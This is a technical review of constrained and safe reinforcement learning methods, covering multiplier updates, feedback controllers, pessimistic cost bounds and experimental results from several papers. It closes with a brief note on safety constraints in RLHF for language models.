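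Fresh episodes don't remove the statistical requirement either. Even with a thousand of them, half weight requires an observed rate of 87.6%. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* uses fresh episodes to decide whether to accept a finished candidate, not to set the weight. If the upper confidence bound on the violation probability is too high, the result is "unresolved".

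### Multipliers set from recent episodes

Several methods from 2026 set the multiplier from recent real episodes instead of the whole history. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, keep a sliding window of episode costs and update the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average of the worst costs in the window − limit))

where η is a step size. With their settings, the worst costs are the upper half. If half the episodes in the window cost 10 and half cost 30, the ordinary average is 20, which is below their limit of 25 and would lower the multiplier. The average of the worst half is 30, so the multiplier rises. They prove that this signal is never weaker than the ordinary average, which means the penalty rises faster and falls more slowly.

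They use real episodes because an earlier method relied on a neural network's prediction of the cost. If the network underestimates the risk early in training, the penalty is too small. This concern is sensible, but none of their experiments tests it by changing only the source of the multiplier's signal. They also don't give the window's length or test different lengths.

On ten simulated robot tasks, Keswani and colleagues report average costs between 0 and 19.2, all below the limit, and the lowest cost of the six methods compared on seven of them. On some tasks, this safety did not reduce the return. On the half-cheetah task, for example, their method had zero cost and the highest return of any method. On a task where a point robot has to circle, however, its return was 46.7 at a cost of 19.2, while a standard learner with a multiplier earned 69.6 at a cost of 4.0. This looks more like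 a failure of optimisation than excess caution, since the standard learner did better on both measures. In a driving simulator, no method met the much stricter limit of 0.1.

The low costs are hard to attribute to the window. Limiting the average of the worst half is stricter than limiting the overall average, so some of the margin below the limit is intended. With the ordinary average, costs were often near or above the limit. The final tests also used a deterministic version of the policy, while the window contained episodes from the randomised training version, so the counted and deployed policies differ here too.

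In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate the multiplier afresh from each batch of episodes. For a fixed policy, the exact solution is a switch between zero when the average cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when it is above. They smooth this switch and add a second cost average that gives more weight to episodes with a high return. The penalty starts when the sum of the two averages exceeds the limit. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would start when that cost exceeded half the limit.

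On a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, the average cost exceeded the limit in 6.7% of logged training updates, compared with 38.7% for a standard learner with an accumulating multiplier. The final returns were almost equal, at 3,200 and 3,206. On a two-legged walker, the share of updates above the limit fell from 41.7% to 13.0%.

A short memory alone doesn't explain the improvement, because recent data helped only in combination with an early penalty. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that calculated the multiplier from each batch in a similar way but started the penalty only at the full limit when costs were equal. On the four-legged robot, this version exceeded the limit in 52.9% of updates, more often than the standard learner. Starting the penalty at a fixed point, half the limit, reduced this to 24.8%. The full method, in which the starting point also depends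 on the current average cost, reduced it to 6.7%. The early penalty kept the final average cost at 19.7, about a fifth below the limit.

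## Multipliers that accumulate violations: dual ascent and feedback control

Most safe reinforcement learners keep the penalty weight from one update to the next and adjust it in small steps. The usual method, dual ascent, raises the Lagrange multiplier λ in proportion to each excess of violations and lowers it in proportion to each shortfall:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (observed violation rate − allowed violation rate))

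The step size η sets how strongly the multiplier reacts. With η = 1 and an allowed rate of 15%, a batch with 5 violations in 20 episodes raises λ by 0.10, and a batch with 1 violation lowers it by 0.10. When the limit is on expected cost, the average cost and the limit *d* replace the observed and allowed violation rates.

The observed rate is a plain fraction. Peng and colleagues, for example, divide the number of safe simulated episodes by the total. Dual ascent therefore ignores uncertainty, like the maximum-likelihood rule, but it doesn't settle above the required rate. The maximum-likelihood learner gives return weight only when there is a gap between the observed rate and the required one. Under dual ascent, the multiplier λ is a sum of past gaps, so it keeps its value after the gap has closed. While the policy is safer than required, λ keeps falling until the policy is back at the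 limit or λ is zero.

Control engineers call this integral control. A heater with integral control would add a little power for every minute the room was below 20 °C and remove a little for every minute it was above. It could settle at exactly 20 °C, while the earlier proportional heater stopped at 18 °C.

The sum corrects only errors that appear in the cost estimate. If the estimate is biased, the policy's true cost settles away from the limit by the size of the bias. Random noise does less harm because positive and negative errors cancel, except when λ is so close to zero that the cut-off removes some of the negative ones.

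### Confidence as a sum of past violations

The Bayesian rule also depends on a running sum, although this isn't obvious from its formula. Let *S* be the surplus of safe episodes, *s* − *p_req* × *n*. Each batch of *N* episodes changes *S* by some amount, and dual ascent changes λ by −η/*N* times the same amount. Until λ first reaches zero,

λ = λ₀ − (η/*N*) × *S*

where λ₀ is the starting value. For the Bayesian rule, the distance between the observed and required rates is *S*/*n*. Dividing it by the standard error, as before, gives

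*c_sat* ≈ Φ(*S* / √(*p_req*(1 − *p_req*) × *n*))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Belzner and Wirsing don't draw this connection, but it follows from their formula and the usual normal approximation. The maximum-likelihood weight, in the same terms, is *S* divided by (1 − *p_req*) × *n*.

All three rules therefore use the same count but divide it by different quantities. The table shows where each settles if return and cost balance at a penalty weight of 1. The values are for a required rate of 0.85, batches of 20, η = 1 and a multiplier that starts at zero, with no early surplus.

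| Rule | Surplus divided by | Surplus at rest, 1,000 episodes | Surplus at rest, 60,000 episodes | Average rate over 60,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | *n* | 75 | 4,500 | 92.5% |
| Bayesian | √*n* | 27 | 204 | 85.34% |
| Dual ascent | A constant | −20 | −20 | 84.97% |

Dual ascent ends with a small deficit because raising λ from 0 to 1 takes 20 excess violations. After that the deficit stays constant, so its effect on the average shrinks. The current policy stays at 85%.

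The Bayesian learner behaves roughly like dual ascent with a step size that shrinks as the record grows. When return has half the weight, one more violation lowers that weight by about 0.10 after 1,000 episodes and by 0.013 after 60,000. The learner may therefore come close to the limit in Particle Dance more because it accumulates violations than because it measures confidence. Adding dual ascent to Belzner and Wirsing's comparison, which didn't include it, would be a good test of this, because dual ascent accumulates violations without calculating confidence.

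Unlike the Bayesian rule, dual ascent discards any surplus that builds up while λ is zero, because λ can't fall below zero. Once λ has first reached zero, it equals η/*N* times the drop in the surplus from its highest point so far. In the earlier example, where the policy's rate dropped from 90% to 80%, the Bayesian weight on return took about 26,500 episodes to reach zero. A multiplier that was at zero when the rate dropped would rise by about 0.05 per batch and reach 1 after 20 batches, or 400 episodes.

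### How the multiplier overshoots

Dual ascent can still over-satisfy a limit, because its multiplier may rise much faster than it can fall. Suppose a specification allows violations in 1% of episodes, and an untrained policy violates the rule in 50%. With step size η, each update raises the multiplier by 0.49η, so ten updates raise it by 4.9η. Even if the policy then stops violating the rule, each update lowers the multiplier by only 0.01η, so undoing the rise takes 490 updates.

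The imbalance depends on how strict the requirement is.

| Required rate | Rise after ten updates with 50% violations | Fall per violation-free update | Violation-free updates to undo the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.5 steps | 0.15 steps | 24 |
| 90% | 4.0 steps | 0.10 steps | 40 |
| 99% | 4.9 steps | 0.01 steps | 490 |
| 99.9% | 4.99 steps | 0.001 steps | 4,990 |

Overshoot would be a minor problem at the required rate in Particle Dance, but at 99.9% it could easily last for the rest of training. A smaller η wouldn't change the last column, because it shrinks the multiplier's rise and fall by the same factor. It would also weaken the penalty, which would probably make the unsafe period last longer.

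Better estimates wouldn't help either. A learner that used its exact violation rate would overshoot by the same amount, because the rate can be far above 1% but never more than one percentage point below it. The excess safety is temporary, unlike under the maximum-likelihood rule, but it remains if training stops early.

The multiplier can also oscillate around its correct value. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to delay. The multiplier responds slowly to a quickly changing policy, so the penalty is too weak while violations are building up and too strong after they have stopped.

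Such swings lower the return even if the average satisfaction rate is right. In the earlier example with three policies, a learner that spent a third of its time on the bold policy and the rest on the timid one would average 85% safe episodes and a return of 6.67. The balanced policy has the same satisfaction rate and a return of 8. The swings also make the final policy depend on when training stops.

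### Separating the integral

Peng and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2021. Their separated proportional-integral method calculates the shortfall Δ, which is the required satisfaction rate minus the observed one, and keeps a running sum *I*:

*I* ← max(0, *I* + *K_S* × Δ)

λ ← max(0, *K_P* × Δ + *K_I* × *I*)

The *K_P* term is the proportional penalty described earlier, and the *K_I* term is dual ascent, which removes the steady-state error. *K_S* provides the separation. It is 1 for shortfalls of up to 5 percentage points, 0.3 for 5 to 20 points, and zero above that.

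In the example that allows a 1% violation rate, ten updates at 50% each have a shortfall of 49 percentage points, so they add nothing to the sum. The penalty is still strong during those updates because the proportional term alone sets λ to 7.35 with the gain of 15 that Peng and colleagues used. That term falls as soon as the policy improves.

They tested the method, with five runs for each method compared, on the car-following task where the purely proportional penalty had missed both the 90% and 99.9% requirements. Plain dual ascent broadly met both, but its satisfaction rate oscillated periodically under the 90% requirement. The combined method met both without such oscillations and earned the most reward of the methods that were safe enough.

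The gains help explain the difference. Peng and colleagues gave plain dual ascent an integral gain of 18 because it had produced "terrible results" with 0.6. The combined method worked with 0.6 because its proportional term handled the sudden changes, so the integral term could change slowly.

Peng and colleagues present most of these results as curves, but they also give numbers for 13 settings of the combined method at the 90% requirement. The average satisfaction rates range from 88.2% to 91.6%, with a mean of 89.9%, and six of the 13 are slightly below 90%. Integral control should produce errors on both sides of the limit like these, with no built-in safety margin. The setting with the highest gain *K_P* was the least consistent, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points across runs.

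The reward comparison is less convincing. The chosen setting earned 23.0, while the other 12 earned between 21.3 and 22.3. Peng and colleagues chose it because it gave the best results, so some of its lead is probably luck. They also selected the gain for plain dual ascent in a preliminary test but don't say how many values they tried.

In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of *K_S*, Peng and colleagues picked five initial policies that were safe less than half the time and trained them to a 99.9% safety requirement, with and without separation. Without separation, the sum rose sharply, the policy became 100% safe, and the multiplier then fell so slowly that the reward stayed low for a long time. With separation, the policy met the requirement and earned more reward. The experiment demonstrates overshoot clearly because the initial policies were chosen to be unsafe, but it doesn't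 show how often overshoot happens in ordinary training.

### Reacting to trends and moving the target

Stooke and colleagues had already added a derivative term in 2020, which gives the full proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller used in industry. This term raises the multiplier while cost is increasing, even if cost is still below the limit, which offsets some of the delay. It has no effect when cost is falling, so it never relaxes the penalty just because the policy is improving.

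The three gains need tuning, and good values for one task may not suit another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* tries to reduce this problem with active disturbance rejection control. The controller uses a small estimator, called an observer, to track how the cost is changing for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or changes in the policy. The controller then adjusts the multiplier to cancel these changes in cost. PID control and dual ascent are special cases of the resulting formula.

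The method also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target that starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. If the cost starts at 100 and the limit is 25, a target with a typical speed setting would be about 80 after ten time units and 28 after fifty. Early in training, the cost exceeds the target only slightly, so the accumulated sum stays small. This prevents overshoot in much the same way as Peng and colleagues' separation, but it explicitly allows early violations of the limit, which may be unacceptable outside a simulator.

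In practice, the new controller still made violations less common. On a simulated racing-car task, a standard learner with dual ascent exceeded its cost limit in 80.9% of training, compared with 72.3% for PID control and 47.1% for the new controller. Average costs were 54.2, 49.0 and 30.1, respectively. In a separate test on the same task, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33.1% to 65.4%, so the target accounted for much of the benefit.

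The claim that the method needs little tuning is harder to accept. When one of its gains increased from 0.01 to 1, the violation rate on the racing-car task rose from 20.4% to 70.0%. The higher rate was still below the PID baseline's 79.3%, but a designer would need guidance on which gain to use.

Lower costs did not have a consistent price. On a swimming task, two learning algorithms ended training with these results:

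| Algorithm and controller | Return | Cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 30.1 | 22.4 | 28.0% |
| PPO with disturbance rejection | 29.4 | 16.8 | 14.2% |
| TRPO with PID | 28.7 | 21.3 | 37.9% |
| TRPO with disturbance rejection | 36.3 | 19.0 | 12.2% |

With PPO, the safer learner had a quarter less cost and about 2% less return. With TRPO, the safer learner also had a higher return, so the PID version must have been well below the return–safety frontier.

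### Extra penalties during violations

Zhang and colleagues address a different limitation. A single multiplier gives risk the same weight everywhere, which they argue makes a policy too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. These errors can cancel in the average, so a learner might meet its overall limit while staying further below it than necessary in most situations.

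Their limit applies to every state separately, and a neural network supplies a multiplier for each one. Training this network with ordinary dual ascent is unstable. Raising the penalty next to an obstacle also raises it in the safe space nearby, and the network can forget the penalty for hazards that the policy no longer visits. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a quadratic penalty, which makes the effective multiplier

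λ + ρ × violation

during a violation. The second term works like proportional control, and its strength ρ grows during training up to a maximum. They also calculate the value that each multiplier should have after an update and fit the network to those values, instead of changing its parameters directly.

They compared their method with seven others on eight simulated tasks, with five runs each. Dual ascent oscillated with either a single multiplier or a multiplier network. PID control and a single multiplier with a quadratic penalty were steadier, but often had lower return. Their method had the best overall balance of return and cost. Its convergence proof assumes that return is a concave function of the policy, which is generally false for neural networks, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. Even with separate multipliers, Zhang and colleagues relaxed their limit from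 zero to 0.1 to avoid overly conservative policies.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps a single multiplier and adds a correction that is also active only during violations. It divides the correction by the squared length of the cost gradient, which measures how strongly the cost responds to a change in the policy. This makes the correction strong where the cost barely responds, and gentler where a small policy change has a large effect, to avoid jumping far inside the limit. Since the correction is zero inside the limit, it doesn't change which policy is best.

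The gentler correction takes longer. On the half-cheetah task, recovery from a violation took an average of 4.2 training rounds where the cost responded weakly and 7.5 where it responded strongly. The slower recovery is acceptable if a short period slightly above the limit is preferable to a long period far below it, which depends on whether violations during training do real damage.

### Separate rules for rising and falling

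Another way to deal with slow recovery is to give the multiplier different rules for rising and falling. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) does this for a hybrid vehicle that must end a trip of 3,605 steps with its battery charge within 0.002 of its 0.55 target. If any of the 48 episodes in a batch misses this range, the multiplier rises in proportion to the average violation. If all 48 succeed, it shrinks by a fixed percentage.

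Shrinking the multiplier by a fixed percentage at each update solves the problem of its long descent. At 1% per update, any multiplier halves in 69 violation-free updates. Dual ascent with an allowed violation rate of 1% would need 245 such updates to halve a multiplier that is 4.9 times the step size.

But the condition for shrinking the multiplier is too strict. Rownak and colleagues wanted 99% of episodes to succeed. A policy that met this target exactly would have at least one failure in 38% of its batches, and the multiplier would rise each time. The required rate doesn't appear in the rule, so the rule effectively targets zero violations, as the maximum-likelihood rule does.

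In their experiments, the multiplier stayed near its maximum of 350 for most of training, and only one of the four runs had enough fully successful batches for it to shrink noticeably. Even with this high multiplier, the policies were far from being too safe. On average, 75.4% of episodes succeeded in the last fifth of training, compared with 27.4% for a standard learner with a Lagrangian penalty. Return was within 3.7% of the best possible.

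In tests with one random seed, the success rate rose from 39.8% to 79.7% when the maximum multiplier was raised from 100 to 350, then fell to 49.2% at 1,000. Rownak and colleagues explain that a very large penalty makes the updates noisy and destabilizes learning. A high multiplier can therefore prevent the learner from finding safe behaviour at all, so it doesn't guarantee over-satisfaction.

They also used a second weight, which rises by 1% after a batch with a success rate below the 99% target and falls by 0.5% after any other batch. These changes balance when about a third of batches fall short. For batches of 48, that corresponds to a success rate of roughly 99.2%, so the ratio of the increase to the decrease puts the balance point close to the target. In practice, the weight reached its own maximum within about 200 updates and stayed there.

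### Measured frontiers

The experiments published with each of these methods show it doing well against alternatives. Spoor and colleagues, who revised their study in March 2026, were not promoting a new update rule. They used four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a simulated robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They then compared three methods at two cost limits per task: dual ascent, a PID controller, and a fixed multiplier chosen for that limit from their curves. With ten random seeds per setting, this took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, including 2,000 for the initial 25 fixed multipliers.

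Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, dual ascent earned the highest return in seven of the 16 comparisons, the PID controller in six and the fixed multiplier in two. On one navigation task, all three exceeded the limit. The best method often changed when only the limit changed.

The average costs support the theory of integral control quite well. At a limit of 25, dual ascent ended between 19.9 and 27.8 on the eight tasks, with a mean of 24.3. The mean was 23.9 for the PID controller but only 10.9 for the fixed multipliers, although Spoor and colleagues had chosen those multipliers to meet the limit. They had read the multipliers from smoothed curves, and cost depends so strongly on the multiplier that a small error has a large effect. Training with a fixed multiplier had no feedback to correct such errors.

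The test of PID control was narrow because it used one setting for all tasks, no derivative term, and a very small integral gain. Under the printed formulas, costs 10 units above the limit would raise the dual ascent multiplier by 0.35 per update, but would raise the accumulated part of the PID multiplier by only 0.001. The PID controller may have been too slow on one navigation task, where its cost was 27.5 against a limit of 10.

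The overly cautious fixed multipliers also show how much return is lost by staying further below the limit than required. The next table compares them with the best method that met the limit of 25 on the same task. The ± values are standard deviations across the ten seeds.

| Task | Fixed multiplier: cost | Fixed multiplier: return | Best method: cost | Best method: return | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
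| Hopper | 6.3 ± 6.3 | 1,292 ± 604 | 24.5 ± 6.2 (dual ascent) | 1,683 ± 38 | 23% |
| Walker | 3.0 ± 3.8 | 2,669 ± 61 | 22.6 ± 5.6 (dual ascent) | 3,128 ± 77 | 15% |
| Half-cheetah | 4.8 ± 3.0 | 2,862 ± 67 | 16.8 ± 28.3 (PID) | 2,965 ± 87 | 3% |
| Circle | 4.8 ± 3.9 | 45.2 ± 1.1 | 23.4 ± 6.6 (PID) | 46.1 ± 1.0 | 2% |

On Hopper and Circle, the fixed multiplier kept the cost roughly 18 to 19 units below that of the best method. Its return was almost a quarter lower on Hopper but hardly lower on Circle. The slope of the frontier explains this difference. Spoor and colleagues found Hopper's frontier is steep at costs below about 25. They describe Circle's frontier as steep below about 20, but the averages in the table suggest most of its drop comes at costs below 5.

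The difference of 390 in return on Hopper is only about twice its standard error, because the fixed multiplier's return varied so much between seeds. Belouadah and colleagues also trained policies on Hopper with a limit of 25 and reached a return of 1,692 at a cost of only 7.1. Spoor and colleagues' dual ascent earned no more return at more than three times that cost, so part of the return it lost on Hopper was probably due to not reaching the frontier. Walker is better evidence of a real trade-off between return and cost, because the spread between seeds is small for both methods.

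The update rule may also matter less than its implementation. In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, a standard learner with dual ascent earned 607 on Hopper at a cost of 22.6. Spoor and colleagues' version, which used the same software library and basic learning algorithm, earned 1,683 at a similar cost.

The spread across seeds matters for anyone who plans to use a single trained policy. Dual ascent on Hopper had an average cost of 24.5 with a standard deviation of 6.2. If the costs follow a normal distribution, about 47% of such runs end above the limit of 25, even though the average meets it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

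## Training against a pessimistic bound on cost

A learner can set a stricter limit by assuming that its cost estimate is too low. Many methods do this because policies trained on plain estimates often take too much risk. In SNES, however, the learner with the plain estimate was more cautious.

### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

Most deep reinforcement learners estimate cost with a critic, a neural network that predicts how much cost will follow an action. Suppose ten policies all have a true expected cost of 25, exactly the limit, and the critic's estimates have random errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. The learner favors the policy with the lowest estimate, which averages 17.3 with ten policies and 12.5 with 100. The chosen policy appears to be well inside the limit, so the multiplier falls, although the true cost is still 25.

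*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traced violations to this effect. An off-policy learner reuses data from earlier policies, so it needs fewer new episodes, but its critic has little data on actions that those policies rarely took. The critic also learns partly from its own predictions, so one low estimate can lower others. On two simulated tasks, a standard off-policy learner's cost predictions were much lower than the average cost of 100 test episodes, and its policies often broke the limit.

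An error in a cost estimate does more harm than an error of the same size in a reward estimate. If a critic overestimates every action's reward by 10 units, the best action still ranks first. A cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms, because the learner compares it with a fixed limit. Wu and colleagues point out that even a small error in the cost estimate can move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

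Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) had already met this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, where they trained simulated robots from camera images alone. When they set the multiplier from the critic's predictions, the bias was large enough to prevent the robots from learning safe policies, and standard corrections didn't help. They therefore set the multiplier from the actual cost of each training episode and used the critic only to identify dangerous actions for the policy. The resulting policies were safe on five of six tasks. On the sixth, in which a four-legged robot walks to a goal, cost stayed slightly above the limit until they tripled the multiplier's step size, which also lowered the return. Keswani and colleagues' 2026 method also uses actual episodes to avoid the critic's bias.

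SNES avoids this selection effect because it counts all 20 episodes in a batch before selecting which variants to follow, then runs new episodes for the next count. Its maximum-likelihood estimate can be out of date, but it isn't the lowest of many noisy ones.

### How an upper bound tightens the limit

The usual remedy is to replace the cost estimate with an upper bound. Wu and colleagues train several critics on the same data from different random starting weights and calculate

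upper bound = average of the estimates + *k* × their standard deviation

The critics' estimates tend to differ more where data are scarcer, so their spread is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. The group of critics, called an ensemble, substitutes for a posterior over the true cost.

Suppose five critics estimate a policy's cost at 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and the limit is 25. The average is 24 and the standard deviation is 2.8. A learner that used the average would lower its multiplier. The upper bound, which is the average plus *k* standard deviations, is 25.4 with *k* = 0.5 and 29.7 with *k* = 2, so a learner that used either bound would raise its multiplier. If the spread stays the same, the learner settles where the average estimate is 23.6 with *k* = 0.5 and 19.3 with *k* = 2.

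Whether this is too cautious depends on the error in the average. If the average is accurate, the learner with *k* = 2 has a true cost of 19.3 and leaves more than a fifth of its allowance unused. If selection has made the average 5.7 too low, the true cost is 25 and the bound exactly corrects the error. Judging by Spoor and colleagues' frontiers, an unnecessary margin would probably sacrifice substantial reward on Hopper and little on Circle.

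The spread can also fail to reflect an error that all the critics share, which is plausible when they have the same design and data. On one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, where costs are rare, the supposed upper bound did not exceed the true cost early in training.

Wu and colleagues tried to make the margin temporary. They added a quadratic penalty like the one in Zhang and colleagues' method, except that theirs also weakens the effective multiplier when the bound is below the limit. This keeps the policy from swinging back and forth, so new data accumulate around the policies the learner uses. The critics' estimates then move closer together, and the margin shrinks. On the two tasks where they tracked the spread of these estimates, it fell towards zero and the bound approached the true cost.

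They also varied *k*. With *k* = 0, violations were much more common, and on two tasks the learner never reached a safe policy. Larger values generally lowered the cost, but very large ones also reduced the return.

In a test on a real advertising platform, the policy could change only once a week, so it had to be reasonably safe before each release. Over four weeks and 204.8 million bidding records, the method earned more than the four alternatives every week. In the last two weeks, it also had the lowest rate of missed targets for advertisers' return on investment. That rate was still 17.3% in the final week, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the others. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the upper bound, because the methods also differed in other ways.

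### The worst of several sampled models

A learner can also be uncertain about the environment itself. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes LAMBDA, which learns to predict what the robot's camera will show next and how much reward and cost will follow. LAMBDA keeps an approximate posterior over the parameters of this world model, draws five versions from it, and simulates the current policy in each. It then updates the multiplier and the policy using the highest of the five cost estimates. It also uses the highest reward estimate, to encourage the robot to try promising behaviour.

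The number of draws determines the safety margin. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so LAMBDA acts roughly like an upper bound with *k* = 1.2. With 20 draws, the margin would be 1.87 standard deviations. Taking more draws would therefore make the learner more conservative, even without new data from the environment.

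LAMBDA was the only method in As and colleagues' comparison that met the cost limit on all six tasks of the Safety Gym benchmark. Its policies were also safer and better at the tasks than those of a version that averaged over the five models instead of taking the highest estimates. This doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism about cost, because averaging also removed the optimism about reward. On three tasks, LAMBDA met the cost limit and still earned as much reward as a version that ignored cost.

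Hogewind and colleagues argue that LAMBDA's pessimism leaves part of the cost allowance unused and so lowers reward. On a navigation task with many hazards, their own method needed about 40% more training steps to reach the same return, but then kept improving, while LAMBDA had levelled off. Their explanation is plausible, but the two methods also use different world models and learning algorithms, which could contribute to the result. Running LAMBDA with the average cost and the optimistic reward would be a cleaner test.

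### A margin that shrinks on schedule

A single draw from the posterior has no built-in margin, because it is about as likely to underestimate the cost as to overestimate it. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, use one draw per episode and add the caution separately. In episode *k*, the learner plans for a limit of *d* − *ε_k* instead of *d*, where

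*ε_k* ≈ 5 × *H*^1.5 × *S* × √*A* / √*k*

*H* is the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of states and *A* the number of actions. The formula omits a factor close to 1. With more episodes, the learner's model improves and the margin shrinks.

The total excess cost due to errors in the model and the sum of the margins both grow with the square root of the number of episodes. Kalagarla and colleagues choose the margins so that the two cancel, and prove that the total expected excess cost then stays below a constant, however long training lasts. This total is the weak sum from the discussion of stored credit, so safe episodes can still offset unsafe ones.

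In the paper's experiment, a wireless base station decides at each of ten steps whether to use a fast service, which it may use five times per episode on average. With 11 states and two actions, the printed margin is about 2,460/√*k* after *k* episodes. This is larger than the whole limit for roughly the first 250,000 episodes. After all 400,000, the margin would still be about 4, so the station could use the fast service only about once per episode on average.

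Kalagarla and colleagues therefore scaled the margin by 0.05 "to avoid excessive pessimism". The scaled margin drops below 5 after about 650 episodes, to 1.3 after 10,000, and to 0.2 by the end. The proof does not cover the scaled version, because the cancellation needs the full margin. Even so, total cost stayed below the total allowance for almost the whole run. The few early violations occurred because the multiplier started at zero and took time to rise. The learner also lost much less reward than a competing algorithm that starts from a known safe policy and relies on it for a long time.

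The theoretical margin has to cover the worst possible environment of a given size, and the base station is a much easier environment. A designer who used this margin untuned would give up most of the return to protect against errors the learner probably doesn't make.

### Caution only where the critic is unsure

An upper bound can also make learning harder. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) criticises the conservative safety critic, an earlier design that pushes cost estimates upwards during training. Safe and dangerous actions can then receive almost the same cost estimate, which gives the policy little guidance on how to change. The resulting caution can reduce return without making the policy much safer.

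Their uncertainty-aware critic varies how far it pushes cost estimates upward. For each stored action, it estimates how strongly a small change in that data point would alter the critic's parameters. The push is larger when the effect is strong, because few similar data points then constrain the estimate. The push also doubles if the predicted cost is above average. The method then moves the cost estimates of the most uncertain actions towards those of similar actions with low uncertainty.

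The table gives the average return and cost of three critics. The cost limits are the thresholds printed beside the tasks.

| Task | Cost limit | Standard critic: return / cost | Conservative critic: return / cost | Uncertainty-aware critic: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
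| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic had a higher return than the conservative critic on four tasks and a lower cost on five. The claimed reduction of about 40% in violations fits the comparison with a learner that had no safety critic, whose cost on CarButton2 was 10.30. On that task, the new critic's cost was only 3% lower than the conservative critic's.

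These results are only weak evidence that the conservative critic was too cautious. It exceeded the cost limit on five of the six tasks, and its cost was lower than the standard critic's on only two. The table's clearest case of excess caution is the standard critic on CarButton2, which stayed below the limit but earned a third of the new critic's return. The new critic met the limit on only two tasks.

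The evidence about guidance is better. On CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of predicted costs with the true hazards. The error in the map's slopes was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for the standard one and 1.95 for the conservative one. Concentrating the caution gave the policy a much more accurate signal of where the hazards were.

### Substitute limits add their own margin

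The way a designer writes the constraint can also add pessimism. For example, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is stricter than necessary when violations cluster, even if the learner knows every probability exactly.

*Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) studies a family of substitutes that count windows of *N* + 1 consecutive steps instead of single steps. A window is unsafe if any step in it is. Each substitute limits the expected number of unsafe windows to δ, the permitted probability of an unsafe episode. This is sufficient because an episode is unsafe only if at least one window is, and the probability of that can't exceed the expected number of unsafe windows. Every policy that meets the substitute limit therefore meets the original one, but not the other way round, so the best return under the substitute can't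 be higher than under the original.

With *N* = 0, the method counts single steps, and with the largest possible *N*, one window covers the whole episode, which recovers the original constraint exactly. Values in between can be stricter than either extreme. With *N* = 5, one isolated unsafe step in the middle of an episode makes six windows unsafe. If δ is 0.05 and all violations are like this, only 0.8% of episodes may contain one, compared with 5% under either the single-step count or the original constraint.

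Chen and Paternain's algorithm uses the windows to reward safe behaviour at each step, but updates the multiplier according to whether the whole episode was safe. This keeps the extra strictness out of the multiplier.

They tested the method on six tasks with a required rate of 95%. Three of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Single steps: return / safe episodes | Windows of six: return / safe episodes | Whole episodes: return / safe episodes |
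|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 374 / 60% | 380 / 87% | 3 / 61% |
| BallCircle | 103 / 63% | 143 / 84% | 18 / 81% |
| CarCircle | 55 / 75% | 64 / 82% | 27 / 96% |

Although the formulation is strict, the learners that counted single steps or windows fell short of 95% on all six tasks, so it did not cause over-satisfaction there. The learner that counted whole episodes reached 95% on two tasks, but with much lower return. A yes-or-no signal for an episode of about 200 steps is noisy and therefore hard to learn from. Windows gave a better balance because they made learning easier, not because they described the limit more accurately.

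### Average harm and confident limits in language models

Training a language model involves the same choice between a plain estimate and a pessimistic bound. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, for example when a user asks for help with a crime.

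Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge the helpfulness and harmfulness of responses separately. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximised reward subject to a limit on average cost. They wanted every response to be harmless, but limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a limit on every response. The average can therefore stay within the limit even if a few responses are very harmful.

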